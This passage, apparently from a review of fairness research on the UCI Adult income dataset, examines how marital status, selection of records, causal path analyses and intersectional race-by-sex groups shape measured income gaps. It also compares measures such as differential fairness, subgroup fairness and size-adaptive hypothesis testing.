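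High cut-offs also make the true positive rate harder to estimate precisely, because it depends only on the people above the line, and few remain. If a third of the people in the test set are women, as in Adult, it would contain about 500 women earning more than $50,000. A true positive rate of around 50% measured on 500 women has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If a higher line halved their number, the margin would grow to about 6 points. Ding and colleagues found the confidence intervals at the highest cut-offs too wide to compare correction methods meaningfully on equal opportunity.

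## How marital status carries the gap between the sexes

In Adult, marital status separates high earners from other people far better than sex does. The table shows the seven marital status values in the 32,561 training rows.

| Marital status | People | Share who are women | Share with the high-income label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married, living with a civilian spouse | 14,976 | 11% | 44.7% |
| Married to a member of the armed forces | 23 | 61% | 43.5% |
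| Divorced | 4,443 | 60% | 10.4% |
| Widowed | 993 | 83% | 8.6% |
| Married, spouse absent | 418 | 49% | 8.1% |
| Separated | 1,025 | 62% | 6.4% |
| Never married | 10,683 | 45% | 4.6% |

The two groups at the top make up 46% of these rows and 85% of the high earners, but only one in nine of their members is a woman. Women outnumber men among divorced, separated and widowed people, and only 6% to 10% of each of these groups are high earners. This imbalance could produce a large gap between the sexes even if women and men of the same marital status were equally likely to be high earners.

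### Giving women the men's mix

The relationship column identifies husbands and wives, so it can be used to compare the sexes within marriage and outside it. Most of the other people in the dataset have never married or are divorced, separated or widowed.

| | Women with the label | Men with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Wives and husbands | 745 of 1,568 (47.5%) | 5,918 of 13,193 (44.9%) |
| Everyone else | 434 of 9,203 (4.7%) | 744 of 8,597 (8.7%) |
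| All | 1,179 of 10,771 (10.9%) | 6,662 of 21,790 (30.6%) |

Wives have the label slightly more often than husbands. Among everyone else, women have it about half as often as men, a gap of 4 points. The overall gap of 19.6 points is much larger than either difference, mostly because 61% of the men are husbands and only 15% of the women are wives.

A standardization shows how much of the gap comes from this mix. It keeps the women's own rates but weights them as if 60.5% of women were wives:

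0.605 × 47.5% + 0.395 × 4.7% = 30.6%

This equals the men's rate, so the gap disappears. The calculation can also run the other way, with men keeping their rates and taking the women's mix. The table shows all four combinations.

| | With the women's mix | With the men's mix |
|---|---|---|
| Women's rates | 10.9% | 30.6% |
| Men's rates | 13.9% | 30.6% |

With the women's mix, a gap of 3 points remains. The answers differ because the men's mix gives most of the weight to wives, the only group in which women have a higher rate than men. The gap therefore disappears with the men's mix only because the calculation applies the rate of 1,568 wives to 61% of all women. The mix of the whole file, in which 45% of people are husbands or wives, is a compromise. It gives women a rate of 24.1% and men 25.1%.

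### The HypDB analysis

HypDB, the tool Salimi and colleagues used to examine Adult, automates this kind of calculation and applies it to many columns at once. The user starts with an ordinary database query, here for the average income label of each sex, which returns 0.11 for women and 0.30 for men. HypDB then uses statistical tests to sort the other columns into two sets. Covariates are supposed to be causes of the grouping variable, sex. Mediators are the other direct causes of the outcome, income. If the distribution of these columns differs between women and men, HypDB labels the query biased and rewrites it in two ways.

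The "total effect" query adjusts for the covariates by dividing the rows into blocks of people who match exactly on every covariate. It discards any block that contains only one sex, averages the label for each sex within each remaining block, and weights each block by its share of the rows. The "direct effect" query also adjusts for the mediators, so it compares women and men who match on both sets of columns. It takes the weights for the mediators from one sex only.

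| Query | Women | Men | Difference between the rates | Difference as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| "Total effect" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.02 | Under 0.02 |
| "Direct effect" | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The printed 0.29 is an error. The correct figure is 0.19, which is 0.30 minus 0.11 and agrees with the counts in the training rows. The printed figure would lead a reader to overestimate how much of the gap the adjustment removed. The remaining differences are small but statistically significant, as even slight ones tend to be in a file this large.

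Salimi and colleagues name marital status, education and occupation among the covariates and mediators. Marital status appears to have been one of the covariates, because the hand calculation with the whole file's mix gave almost the same rates, 24.1% and 25.1%. The direct-effect rates are close to the women's original rate of 11%, as expected if the weights came from the women. With those weights, adjusting for marital status alone leaves a gap of 3 points, and adding the other columns reduces it to about one.

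HypDB also ranks the columns by their "responsibility" for the bias. Marital status scores 0.58, education 0.13, capital gains 0.07, and working hours and age 0.04 each. It would be easy to conclude that marital status explains 58% of the income gap, but the score measures something else. The definition is

responsibility of Z = [I(T; V) − I(T; V | Z)] / (the same quantity summed over all the columns in V)

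where T is sex, V is the full set of columns, Z is one of them, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Salimi and colleagues note that the top line simplifies to H(T) + H(Z) − H(TZ), where H measures uncertainty. This is the information that column Z alone gives about sex. Income does not appear in the formula, so a column could have a high responsibility without affecting income at all.

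A finer ranking does take income into account. It puts highest the combinations of values that contribute strongly both to the link between sex and a column and to the link between that column and income. For marital status, the top two are married men with high incomes and single women with low incomes. Salimi and colleagues concede that Adult does not meet the assumptions needed for causal conclusions, but still consider the report illuminating.

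### A mediator, not a confounder

Salimi and colleagues introduce HypDB with an example about flights. American Airlines had fewer delays than United across four airports combined, but more delays at each one. United flew more often from Rochester, where delays were common. The airport is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the choice of airline and the delay, so a fair comparison of the airlines must use flights from the same airport.

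Marital status cannot affect the sex a person was born with. But if sex affects whether people marry, and marriage affects their income, then marital status is a mediator, and part of the effect of sex on income passes through it. Adjusting for marital status removes that part, which is reasonable for estimating the effect that remains but not the total effect.

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) point out in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* that when nothing in the data causes the protected attribute, its total effect equals the plain difference between the groups. For sex in Adult, that is about 0.19, not 0.02. The same follows from HypDB's theory, in which a grouping variable without causes needs no covariates. The tool probably adjusted anyway because it uses only statistical tests to tell causes from effects. Its method works only if the grouping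 variable has at least two causes that are not directly linked to each other, and sex has no causes in the file. The "total effect" of 0.02 is therefore closer to a rough direct effect.

Even the direct effect of sex is uncertain. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) draw a causal graph of Adult in which marital status and income share an unobserved cause. Good health, for instance, could make people more likely both to marry and to earn well. If such a cause exists, the direct effect can't be determined even with more rows, because we can't tell how much of the link between marriage and income comes from marriage itself. The estimate of 0.01 holds only if no such cause exists. Income may also influence marriage, and some people in Adult earned their recorded income before they married.

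### How missing wives create the pattern

Adjustment can also mislead if the selection of records created the link between sex and marital status. In an invented survey of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 600 people of each sex are married. A filter then drops most of the wives and keeps mainly those who are their family's main earner.

| High earners among | Whole survey | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
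| Husbands | 180 of 600 | 180 of 600 |
| Wives | 36 of 600 | 33 of 70 |
| Unmarried men | 32 of 400 | 32 of 400 |
| Unmarried women | 20 of 400 | 20 of 400 |

In the whole survey, 21.2% of the men and 5.6% of the women are high earners. The two sexes have the same mix of marital statuses, so standardizing leaves the gap at 15.6 points. After the filter, the women's rate is 11.3%, and standardizing to the men's mix raises it to 30.3%, above the men's 21.2%. An analyst with only the filtered file would conclude that marital status explains more than the entire gap, although by the same method it explains none of the gap in the whole survey.

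Something similar probably happened in Adult. In the larger census file, which includes nearly all the wives, about 41% of women and 44% of men of all ages live with a spouse, a gap of 3 points. In Adult's training rows, the gap between the share of women who are wives and the share of men who are husbands is 46 points. The larger file also uses personal income, and Le Quy and colleagues found about five times as many men as women among its high earners who live with a civilian spouse. Since each of these couples has one husband and one wife, husbands were about five times as likely as wives to have a high income. In Adult, wives appear slightly more likely than husbands to have one.

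Marriage is closely connected with the income gap in the survey, but not in the way HypDB's adjustment implies. Women were almost as likely as men to be living with a spouse, and wives earned much less than husbands, so standardizing the larger file for marital status would leave nearly all of the gap in place.

Le Quy and colleagues learned a network from Adult that contains an arrow from sex to race, although neither can cause the other. This is another sign that the choice of records can distort the links between columns.

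### Measuring the effect along particular paths

Other researchers have tried to split the effect of sex on income in Adult into fair and unfair parts. They draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects, then decide which paths from sex to income to count as unfair. The path-specific effect is the change in income that would result if a person's sex changed along those paths but stayed the same along the others. Three analyses of Adult take this approach, and all of them count the paths through marital status as unfair.

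Zhang and colleagues learned most of their graph from the data. They reduced each of 11 columns to two values so that the computation would finish. They also fixed a rough order in time, with sex, age, race and native country first, then education and marital status, then everything else, including occupation and income. A standard algorithm found the arrows within these limits. They called the arrow from sex straight to income direct discrimination, and the effect along every path through marital status indirect discrimination. They treated marital status like the postcode in "redlining", where lenders use an address as a stand-in for race.

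They estimated a direct effect of 0.025 and an indirect effect of 0.175. Their threshold for discrimination was 0.05, which they took from British 1975 legislation on sex discrimination, so they concluded that Adult contains significant indirect discrimination against women but no direct discrimination.

The hand calculation above comes close to both estimates. Applying men's rates to the women's mix gives a rate 3.0 points above the women's actual rate, which corresponds to the direct effect. Applying women's rates to the men's mix gives a rate 19.7 points above the women's actual rate, which corresponds to the indirect effect. Together these exceed the actual gap of 19.6 points, because being married raises the women's rate by more than it raises the men's. Zhang and colleagues warn that direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total.

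This agreement also means that the estimate of 0.175 depends on the same few wives and on the filter that removed the others. The paper reports 65,123 rows for Adult, which is exactly the full file of 48,842 plus a second copy of its 16,281 test rows. If those rows were counted twice, the effect on the estimates was probably small, because the test rows resemble the rest.

To remove the discrimination, Zhang and colleagues changed the probability of a high income for each combination of its direct causes just enough to bring both effects under 0.05. The modified data had a direct effect of 0.013 and an indirect effect of 0.049. Two kinds of classifier trained on such data had indirect effects of 0.041 and 0.042 in their predictions for new people, with an accuracy of about 80.5%. The researchers also tried an earlier method that alters the other columns until they no longer reveal a person's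 sex. The training data it produced had an indirect effect of 0.050, but the classifiers' predictions still had an indirect effect of about 0.167, with an accuracy of about 81.4%.

### Nabi and Shpitser's fair world

Nabi and Shpitser drew their graph by hand. Age and nationality are background factors. Sex can affect marital status, education, a group of three job variables (occupation, weekly hours and type of employer) and income. Marital status can affect education, the job variables and income. They treat the arrow from sex to income as unfair, along with every path that begins with the arrow from sex to marital status. They treat an effect of sex that runs only through education or the job variables as fair.

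They fitted a logistic regression for income and linear regressions for the variables between sex and income. The logarithm of the unfair effect is then the sum, over all unfair paths, of the product of the coefficients along each path. For example, the path from sex through marital status to income contributes (effect of sex on marital status) × (effect of marital status on income).

Nabi and Shpitser estimated an odds ratio of 3.16, meaning that a woman's odds of a high income would be 3.16 times as high if her sex and marital status were what they would have been for a man. Odds are the probability of having a high income divided by the probability of not having one. A woman with the average chance of 10.9% has odds of 0.122, and multiplying those odds by 3.16 raises her chance to about 28%. Men's actual rate is 30.6%, so on this analysis most of the gap is unfair.

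Nabi and Shpitser then looked for a "fair world", the model that fits the data best while keeping the odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05. A new person's recorded marital status, education and job come from the real world and already reflect the unfair effect, so the method ignores them and averages over the values the person might have had in the fair world. The prediction therefore uses only sex, age and nationality. Accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, below the 76% that always predicting "no" would achieve. Some disagreement with the recorded labels is intentional, because the method treats the world they come from as unfair, but the predictions would be of little use to a bank.

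Deleting the sex column left accuracy unchanged, but Nabi and Shpitser reject this simpler correction because marital status still carries the unfair effect. They also criticize Zhang and colleagues for repairing the training data but then applying the classifier to new people's unrepaired records, which does not guarantee fair predictions. This objection is sound in principle, although the predictions in the Adult experiment stayed under the threshold.

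### Correcting marital status instead of ignoring it

To avoid discarding so much information, Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, remove only what the unfair paths contributed to a person's marital status, education and other affected values.

In a simplified example with invented coefficients, a model gives an unmarried woman a score of 5 for the chance of a high income, and adds 40 for being married and 3 for being a man. Suppose men are 46 percentage points more likely than women to be married. The unfair effect of being a man is then 3 + 0.46 × 40 = 21.4 points. If women are the baseline, the method takes 21.4 points from every man's score. A married man falls from 48 to 26.6, and an unmarried man from 8 to −13.4. The two men still differ by 40 points, because the method removes only the part of marital status that comes from sex. Averaging over marital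 status, as Nabi and Shpitser do, would give both men the same score.

The negative score shows why simple sums are not enough for yes/no outcomes. For these outcomes, Chiappa and Gillam use neural networks that estimate the hidden individual factors behind a person's record, then recalculate the record as if the person had the baseline sex along the unfair paths.

The version Chiappa published in 2019 applied the method to Adult using Nabi and Shpitser's unfair paths. *Causal Multi-Level Fairness* (2020) repeated the experiment on the same graph with an accuracy of 78.87%, which it describes as consistent with Chiappa's result. Always answering "no" is about 3 percentage points less accurate than this and 4 points more accurate than Nabi and Shpitser's corrected model.

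*Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) reports that, in its experiments on Adult, the model approved a smaller share of people with Chiappa's correction than without it. Closing a gap by approving fewer people may not be what anyone wanted. The paper's alternative leaves everyone's sex as recorded. When the unfair links are those from sex and from marital status to income, it uses "married" as the reference value for a woman's marital status.

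The data may also be unable to support these estimates. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) examines how causal graphs change when a dataset contains only selected people. Estimating path-specific effects generally requires a correct graph in which the unexplained influences on each variable are independent of one another, and selection can make them dependent. The paper concludes that the Adult experiments of Chiappa and of Nabi and Shpitser do not meet the conditions that would guarantee their estimates. This is a practical concern because Becker's filter selected people partly by income, the outcome that all these analyses try to explain.

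### Whether a difference that runs through marriage is discrimination

Statistics cannot settle which paths are unfair, and Nabi and Shpitser say that the choice depends on the domain. In their example of a construction agency, a strength test may legitimately affect hiring even if men do better on it, because the work is physical, but the same test would be unfair for accountants. The number of children an applicant has should not count for either job, since women's careers should not suffer because they bear children. They treat the path through marital status in Adult as unfair for similar reasons. They imagine a bank that uses predicted income to decide whom to lend to, and in the United States the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status. *Causal Multi-Level Fairness* also notes that marital status can be a protected attribute in its own right.

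*Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (2016) reaches the same judgement from the data. It compares women in Adult with men who have similar characteristics relevant to income, such as education. Married women living with a spouse are 1.2% ahead, while other women are 20.2% behind, and those in clerical jobs 27.4% behind. The paper calls this unfair treatment because marital status "intuitively should not affect income". However, unmarried women are only 4 points behind unmarried men in the training rows. The 20-point difference is possible only if many of the men in the comparison are husbands, so it probably reflects the advantage of being married more than the disadvantage of being a woman.

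*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) takes the strictest position. Its basic definition counts the whole effect of sex as unfair, whatever path it takes. A prediction is fair to a person only if it would have been the same had they been of the other sex, with all the consequences that would have followed. This definition does not require sorting the paths into fair and unfair ones, though the paper also offers a variant that allows some to be exempted.

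The opposing view is that discrimination means treating someone differently because of their sex, and that decision-makers are not responsible for differences that arise elsewhere. An American appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different sex "and everything else had been the same". On this view, marital status is part of "everything else", so only the direct effect counts, which in Adult is between 1 and 3 points. Salimi and colleagues also describe gender discrimination as a question about the direct effect of gender on income. In a well-known precedent, women had a lower overall admission rate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, largely because they applied to more selective departments. Chiappa and Gillam accept that an effect through the choice of department is not unfair, but they treat the effect through marital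 status in Adult as unfair.

Whether marriage resembles a choice of department depends partly on how freely couples decide who does the paid work. If a wife works fewer hours because both partners prefer it, her lower income may not be unfair. If she works fewer because employers pay her less or expect mothers to be less committed, the choice results from discrimination. The Adult dataset includes weekly hours but not why people work those hours.

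*Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (Ghai, 2023) describes an experiment in which people without training in the field saw how much weight an income-prediction model gave to each feature. One complained of "too much weight put into being married", another thought occupation should have a more positive influence than marital status, and a third asked how divorce could be a positive thing. Ghai's own tool lets users weaken or delete any arrow in a causal graph that they consider unfair and see how the data change.

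Both sides of the argument assume that the arrow from marital status to income represents an effect on people's earnings. In Adult, part of it is probably an accounting rule, since a husband's label can include his wife's earnings. An unmarried woman who earns as much as he does may get the opposite label, and neither discrimination nor her choices about work would explain the difference. The larger census file would be better for testing the two views. It includes almost all the wives and records personal incomes, so joint tax returns cannot explain its fivefold difference between husbands and wives.

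## Race, and the groups formed by race, sex and marital status together

The share of high earners in Adult varies less by race than by sex or marital status, but the gap between Black and white people is still wide. Tramèr and colleagues ran the program FairTest on half of the file and found that 12% of Black people there had incomes above $50,000, compared with 25% of white people and 27% of Asian people. The other 426 people in that half belong to Adult's two smallest racial categories, and 50 of them (12%) had incomes above $50,000.

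FairTest also searched for groups in which race and income have a stronger link. It reported such a link among people aged 42 or under who work up to 55 hours a week, and among the federal employees in that group. The gaps and ratios below come from its published counts.

| Group | Black people with high income | White people with high income | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12.2% of 2,348 | 25.1% of 20,885 | 12.9 | 0.49 |
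| Aged 42 or under, up to 55 hours | 6.7% of 1,509 | 17.2% of 12,211 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| Federal employees in that group | 8.8% of 68 | 37.3% of 244 | 28.5 | 0.24 |
| Everyone older or working longer hours | 22.2% of 839 | 36.2% of 8,674 | 14.0 | 0.61 |

Tramèr and colleagues describe Black people as strongly disfavoured in the younger group. The ratio supports this, but the gap in percentage points is narrower than in the whole file because few younger people of either race earn more than $50,000. Among federal employees the gap is wider by both measures, but only six of the 68 Black employees are high earners. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), but its size is very uncertain. FairTest estimates the strength of the link at between 0.009 and 0.131 on its scale from 0 to 1, which overlaps the range of 0.006 to 0.014 for the whole file.

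For sex, the whole-file range is 0.038 to 0.054, so a person's sex gives much more information about their label than their race does. Kokhlikyan, Alsallakh and colleagues (2022) used a related measure in *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* and found about four times as much information in sex as in race. One reason for the difference is that 86% of the people in Adult are white, so race seldom distinguishes one record from another.

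### Race and sex together

The next table covers the 45,222 records without missing values, the version of Adult that Kokhlikyan and colleagues break down by sex and race.

| | Men with the label | Women with the label | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8,752 of 27,020 (32.4%) | 1,455 of 11,883 (12.2%) | 26.2% |
| Black | 408 of 2,144 (19.0%) | 126 of 2,084 (6.0%) | 12.6% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 304 of 867 (35.1%) | 65 of 436 (14.9%) | 28.3% |
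| American Indian | 39 of 269 (14.5%) | 14 of 166 (8.4%) | 12.2% |
| Other | 36 of 227 (15.9%) | 9 of 126 (7.1%) | 12.7% |
| All | 9,539 of 30,527 (31.2%) | 1,669 of 14,695 (11.4%) | 24.8% |

The share of people labelled as earning more than $50,000 ranges from 6.0% for Black women to 35.1% for Asian men, a factor of nearly six. The factor is 2.8 for sex alone and 2.3 for race alone. The separate tables for race and sex also don't show how the combined groups rank. Black people have less than half the rate of white people, but Black men have a higher rate than white or Asian women. Asian people have the highest rate of any race, but the rate for Asian women is only 15%.

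Part of the gap between Black and white people in how often they have the label comes from their different sex ratios. Women make up 49% of the Black people in these records and 31% of the white people. If Black people had the same sex ratio as white people and kept their own rates for each sex, 15.1% of them would have the label instead of 12.6%, and the gap would shrink from 13.6 points to 11.2. The difference in sex ratio is probably another result of the rule that dropped most working wives from the file. Black women in the United States were less likely than white women to be married in the 1990s, so the rule would have removed a smaller share of them.

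Marriage may also affect the race gap through the label. If a married man's label usually reflects the couple's income, a group with a smaller share of married men will have a smaller share of high-income labels, even when its members earn as much as other people.

Whether the disadvantages of race and sex add up depends on the scale. White women's rate is 20.1 percentage points below white men's, and Black men's is 13.4 points below white men's. Subtracting both differences from white men's rate would give Black women a rate of about −1%, which is impossible. Their actual rate is 6.0%, so in percentage points their combined disadvantage is smaller than the sum of the two.

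Ratios give a different answer. The proportion of high earners among white women is 38% of that among white men, and for Black men it is 59%. Applying both ratios to the white men's rate gives an expected rate of 7.2% for Black women, or 150 high earners, but the file has 126. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. If the ratios are calculated using odds, as in logistic regression, the expected number is 134, and the shortfall of eight is well within chance. A logistic regression with separate terms for race and sex but no interaction term would therefore fit these four groups well.

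Wives are slightly more likely than husbands to be labelled as earning over $50,000, probably because of the selection that left so few wives in the data, while other women are less likely than other men to have that label. Because the direction of the sex difference changes with marital status, the two interact on any scale.

### What intersectionality adds

The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989, partly in response to a lawsuit against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and those it hired afterward lost their jobs when it laid off its most recent recruits. Some of them sued. The court found no sex discrimination, because the company had employed white women for years. It treated race as a separate claim and did not let the women combine the two. Crenshaw argued that the law recognized the experiences of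 white women and of Black men, but not a disadvantage specific to Black women.

A table of race by sex can detect a case like this one, where the hiring figures for women and for Black people could each look acceptable while the figure for Black women was zero. But Crenshaw was writing about how employers and courts produce a disadvantage, and the table shows only the result. The 6.0% for Black women in Adult could reflect hiring, pay, schooling, working hours or the way the label treats married couples. The table also leaves out the women whom the selection rule removed.

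### Differential fairness

Checking each attribute separately can miss unfairness to groups formed by combining them, a problem called fairness gerrymandering. Suppose a classifier approves every Black man and every white woman, and rejects every white man and every Black woman. If the four groups are the same size, it approves half of each sex and half of each race, so it has no demographic parity gap on either attribute.

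Differential fairness was designed for this problem. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018), James Foulds and colleagues compare every combined group with every other. A process is ε-differentially fair if, for each possible outcome y and each pair of groups i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | group i) / P(y | group j) ≤ e^ε

An ε of 0 means that every group has the same chance of each outcome. The smallest ε that satisfies the condition measures the inequality, and it equals the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' chances of the same outcome. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes the measure as an extension of the 80% rule that replaces the fixed threshold with a sliding scale. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of about 0.22.

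For the labels in Adult, the largest ratio is between Asian men and Black women:

ε = ln(35.1% / 6.0%) = 1.76

The low-income outcome must also satisfy the condition, but its largest ratio is 94.0% / 64.9%, which has a natural logarithm of 0.37, so the high-income outcome determines ε. The value of ε is 1.01 for sex alone and 0.84 for race alone.

ε for combined groups can never be lower than ε for one of the attributes alone. Women's overall rate is an average of the rates of white women, Black women and so on, so it lies between the highest and lowest of them. A bound on ε for the combined groups therefore also holds for women and for Black people, but separate bounds for sex and race do not guarantee the same protection for Black women. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* illustrates this with an invented admissions process, in which ε is 0.23 for gender and 0.87 for race but 1.51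 for the two together. In that example, one gender has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall.

The same comparison can be made on a classifier's predictions, and subtracting the ε of the data from the ε of the predictions shows how much inequality the classifier added. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) extended the measure to true positive and false positive rates, using Adult as the running example.

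### Subgroup fairness

Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2018, which takes the size of each group into account. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, write the condition as

P(S) × |P(h = 1) − P(h = 1 | S)| ≤ γ

for every group S, where P(S) is the group's share of the population, h = 1 means a prediction of high income, and γ is the largest violation allowed. The gap is between the group's rate and the overall rate, and the group's share scales it down. The table applies the formula to the labels in Adult, whose overall rate is 24.8%.

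| Group | Share of records | High-income rate | Gap from overall rate | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59.7% | 32.4% | 7.6 points above | 0.045 |
| White women | 26.3% | 12.2% | 12.5 points below | 0.033 |
| Black women | 4.6% | 6.0% | 18.7 points below | 0.0086 |
| Women of "Other" race | 0.3% | 7.1% | 17.6 points below | 0.0005 |

Ranking the groups by the size of their violation gives almost the reverse of the order expected from differential fairness. White men have the largest violation because there are so many of them, and Black women have one about a fifth as large. With γ set at 0.01, Black women would pass the test even though their rate is a quarter of the average.

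If Black women had the overall rate, 390 more of them would have the high-income label. Their weighted gap is those 390 people as a share of the 45,222 records, or 0.86%. White men have about 2,050 more high-income labels than they would at the overall rate. Němeček and colleagues also prove that the group with the largest weighted gap is always the one whose share of high-income people differs most from its share of low-income people. Black women, for example, are 1.1% of the people with the high-income label and 5.8% of the rest.

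*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, by Usman Gohar and Lu Cheng, objects that the weighting may leave small groups unprotected even when they face a high level of unfairness. This is a serious objection for this dataset because the groups with the lowest rates are all small. The argument for the weighting is that a large gap in a group of 20 people may be due to chance in sampling, so the formula gives it little influence. Differential fairness has the opposite weakness, because the most extreme group determines its value, however small that group is.

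### Groups too small to measure

Two sexes, five races and seven marital statuses make 70 combined groups. The 32,561 training rows average 465 people per group but are very unevenly distributed. Ten of the groups are for people with a spouse in the armed forces, and only 23 people in the training rows have one. If the racial mix were the same in every marital status, about half of the 70 groups would have fewer than 30 people, and the group of widowed men of "Other" race would have one or two.

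High-income rates for very small groups are unreliable. *PLUTO* (2014), a paper on regression trees that uses Adult as an example, reports a rate of 50% for women with a spouse in the armed forces, slightly above the rate for women with a civilian spouse. The training rows contain only 14 women with a spouse in the armed forces, so one more high earner among them would raise the rate by about seven points.

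Which group has the lowest rate in the race-by-sex table also depends on the rows used. Morina and colleagues used the training rows and found that women of "Other" race were furthest from the overall rate. Six of the 109 women in that group (5.5%) are labeled as earning more than $50,000, compared with 90 of 1,555 Black women (5.8%). In the 45,222 complete records, which include test rows, Black women have the lower rate. The choice of rows can therefore change which group determines a measure such as differential fairness.

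Empty cells are worse. If a group has two people and neither has the label, its rate is zero, and ε is infinite. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* and Morina and colleagues avoid this by smoothing, which adds invented observations to each group:

smoothed rate = (high earners + α) / (people + α + β)

With α and β both at 1, the group of two has a smoothed rate of 1/4, or 25%. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.3, the rate is 4.2%. Compared with the 35.1% rate for Asian men, these rates give an ε of 0.34 and 2.13 respectively, although the data are the same. Němeček and colleagues criticize differential fairness for this reason, and say that with many protected attributes its value depends mostly on the smoothing. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018), also by Foulds and colleagues, instead fits a probabilistic model that estimates uncertainty. Morina and colleagues consider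 this approach elegant but say that it needs careful tuning and more computation.

### Testing whether a gap is real

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace fixed thresholds with a statistical test that adapts to group size. They measure the demographic parity gap between a group and everyone else, and test whether it could be due to chance. If the group and everyone else each have at least 30 high and 30 low predictions, a standard formula gives a confidence interval. Otherwise, the method starts by assuming that all rates are equally plausible, updates that assumption with the data, and draws random samples from the result to find an interval that contains the gap with 95% probability. A group counts as unfairly treated only if the interval excludes zero.

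The researchers trained a boosted decision tree model on Adult, and its accuracy averaged 87.0% over 20 random splits of the data. They tested groups defined by race, sex and age band, alone and in combination. The table shows the ranges for four groups. A negative number means the model predicts high income less often for the group than for others.

| Group | People in the test data | Standard formula | Small-sample method |
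|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "Other" race | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

For the two girls, the standard formula gives a gap of about 20 points with a margin of error of less than one point. The margin is so small because the model predicted low income for both, which leaves no variation in the group and makes their rate of zero look almost certain. The small-sample method gives a range from 19 points below other people to 49 points above them, which better reflects the uncertainty in a group of two. For the 1,522 Black people, both methods give a gap of between 10 and 13 points.

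With a fixed limit of 10 points, Ferrara and colleagues found Adult groups whose gaps exceeded the limit but could have arisen by chance, and a large group whose gap was within the limit but clearly real. No single cut-off on the size-weighted measure separated the real gaps from the others either. Their own test found 1,097 violations over the 20 splits, or about 55 per split out of at most 89 groups. The total rose to 1,159 when they used the standard formula for nearly every group, however small.

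Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence of disadvantage, which the researchers call a resolution limit. If a model predicts low income for 90% of people, the test can detect a disadvantage only in a group of at least 35 members, all with low predictions. This is because 35 people who each have a 90% chance of a low prediction will all receive one about 2.5% of the time. At 80%, which is closer to the model's predictions on Adult, the minimum is about 17. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the region below the limit a "no-power zone". The test would report no violation for a group in that zone even if the group faced severe discrimination.

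*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) trains a model using a likelihood ratio, a statistic that compares how well the predictions fit two separate rates, one for the group and one for everyone else, with how well they fit a single shared rate. It uses the confidence intervals of Ferrara and colleagues only to check the finished model. The paper defines the "significant excess" of a gap as the distance between zero and the nearest end of the gap's confidence interval. Under the standard formula, the excess is 0.097 for the Black people in the table above and zero for the Asian men over 65, because their interval includes zero.

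The paper deliberately makes Adult difficult by combining race, sex, age band and US or foreign origin, and by training on only 4,522 records. The groups overlap, and each of the approximately 228 groups has an average of 20 training records, about five of them with the high-income label. In the test data, a true positive rate gap could be calculated for about 221 groups. For a model without correction, about 61 of these gaps were statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

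The method, called SAFER, adds a penalty during training that falls mainly on gaps larger than chance could explain, while the comparison methods penalize every gap, including those that come from noise. The researchers compared the methods' log loss at settings that at least halved the average excess. Log loss is lower for better models and rises sharply with confident wrong predictions. SAFER scored 0.383, and the best alternative, a plain penalty on squared gaps, scored 0.411. Three other well-known methods never halved the excess at any setting tried. An uncorrected model scored about 0.33 in a smaller set of runs, so even SAFER makes predictions noticeably worse.

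This approach can miss real gaps in the smallest groups. In artificial data with a true gap of 15 points, the likelihood ratio confirmed the gap in 95% of runs when the group had about 120 people with the positive label, but in only 9% when it had about five. In most runs with the smaller group, SAFER would do little to correct the gap. The paper recommends treating such a group as unresolved and looking for other evidence, such as the features a decision uses and the documented practice of the institution that makes it. Crenshaw drew on similar evidence, since the General Motors case depended on the company's hiring history and its layoff rule.

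### Merging everyone who is not white

Most researchers handle small groups more simply, by combining them. Adult's five races are White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other. These categories follow federal standards from 1977 and use dated terms, including "Eskimo", which many Indigenous people of the Arctic consider offensive. The US government revised the standards in 1997 to separate Asian people from Pacific Islanders and let people choose more than one race, and in 2024 to add a category for Middle Eastern and North African people. Adult has no column for Hispanic origin, although the survey recorded it.

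AIF360, a fairness toolkit from IBM, by default reduces Adult's race categories to "White" and "Non-white" and labels white people as the privileged class. *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (2020) studies combined groups but also uses only two races, which with two sexes gives four groups. White people make up 86% of the records. Le Quy and colleagues apply the same division to the larger census file, where 6.7% of white people and 3.2% of non-white people have personal incomes above $50,000.

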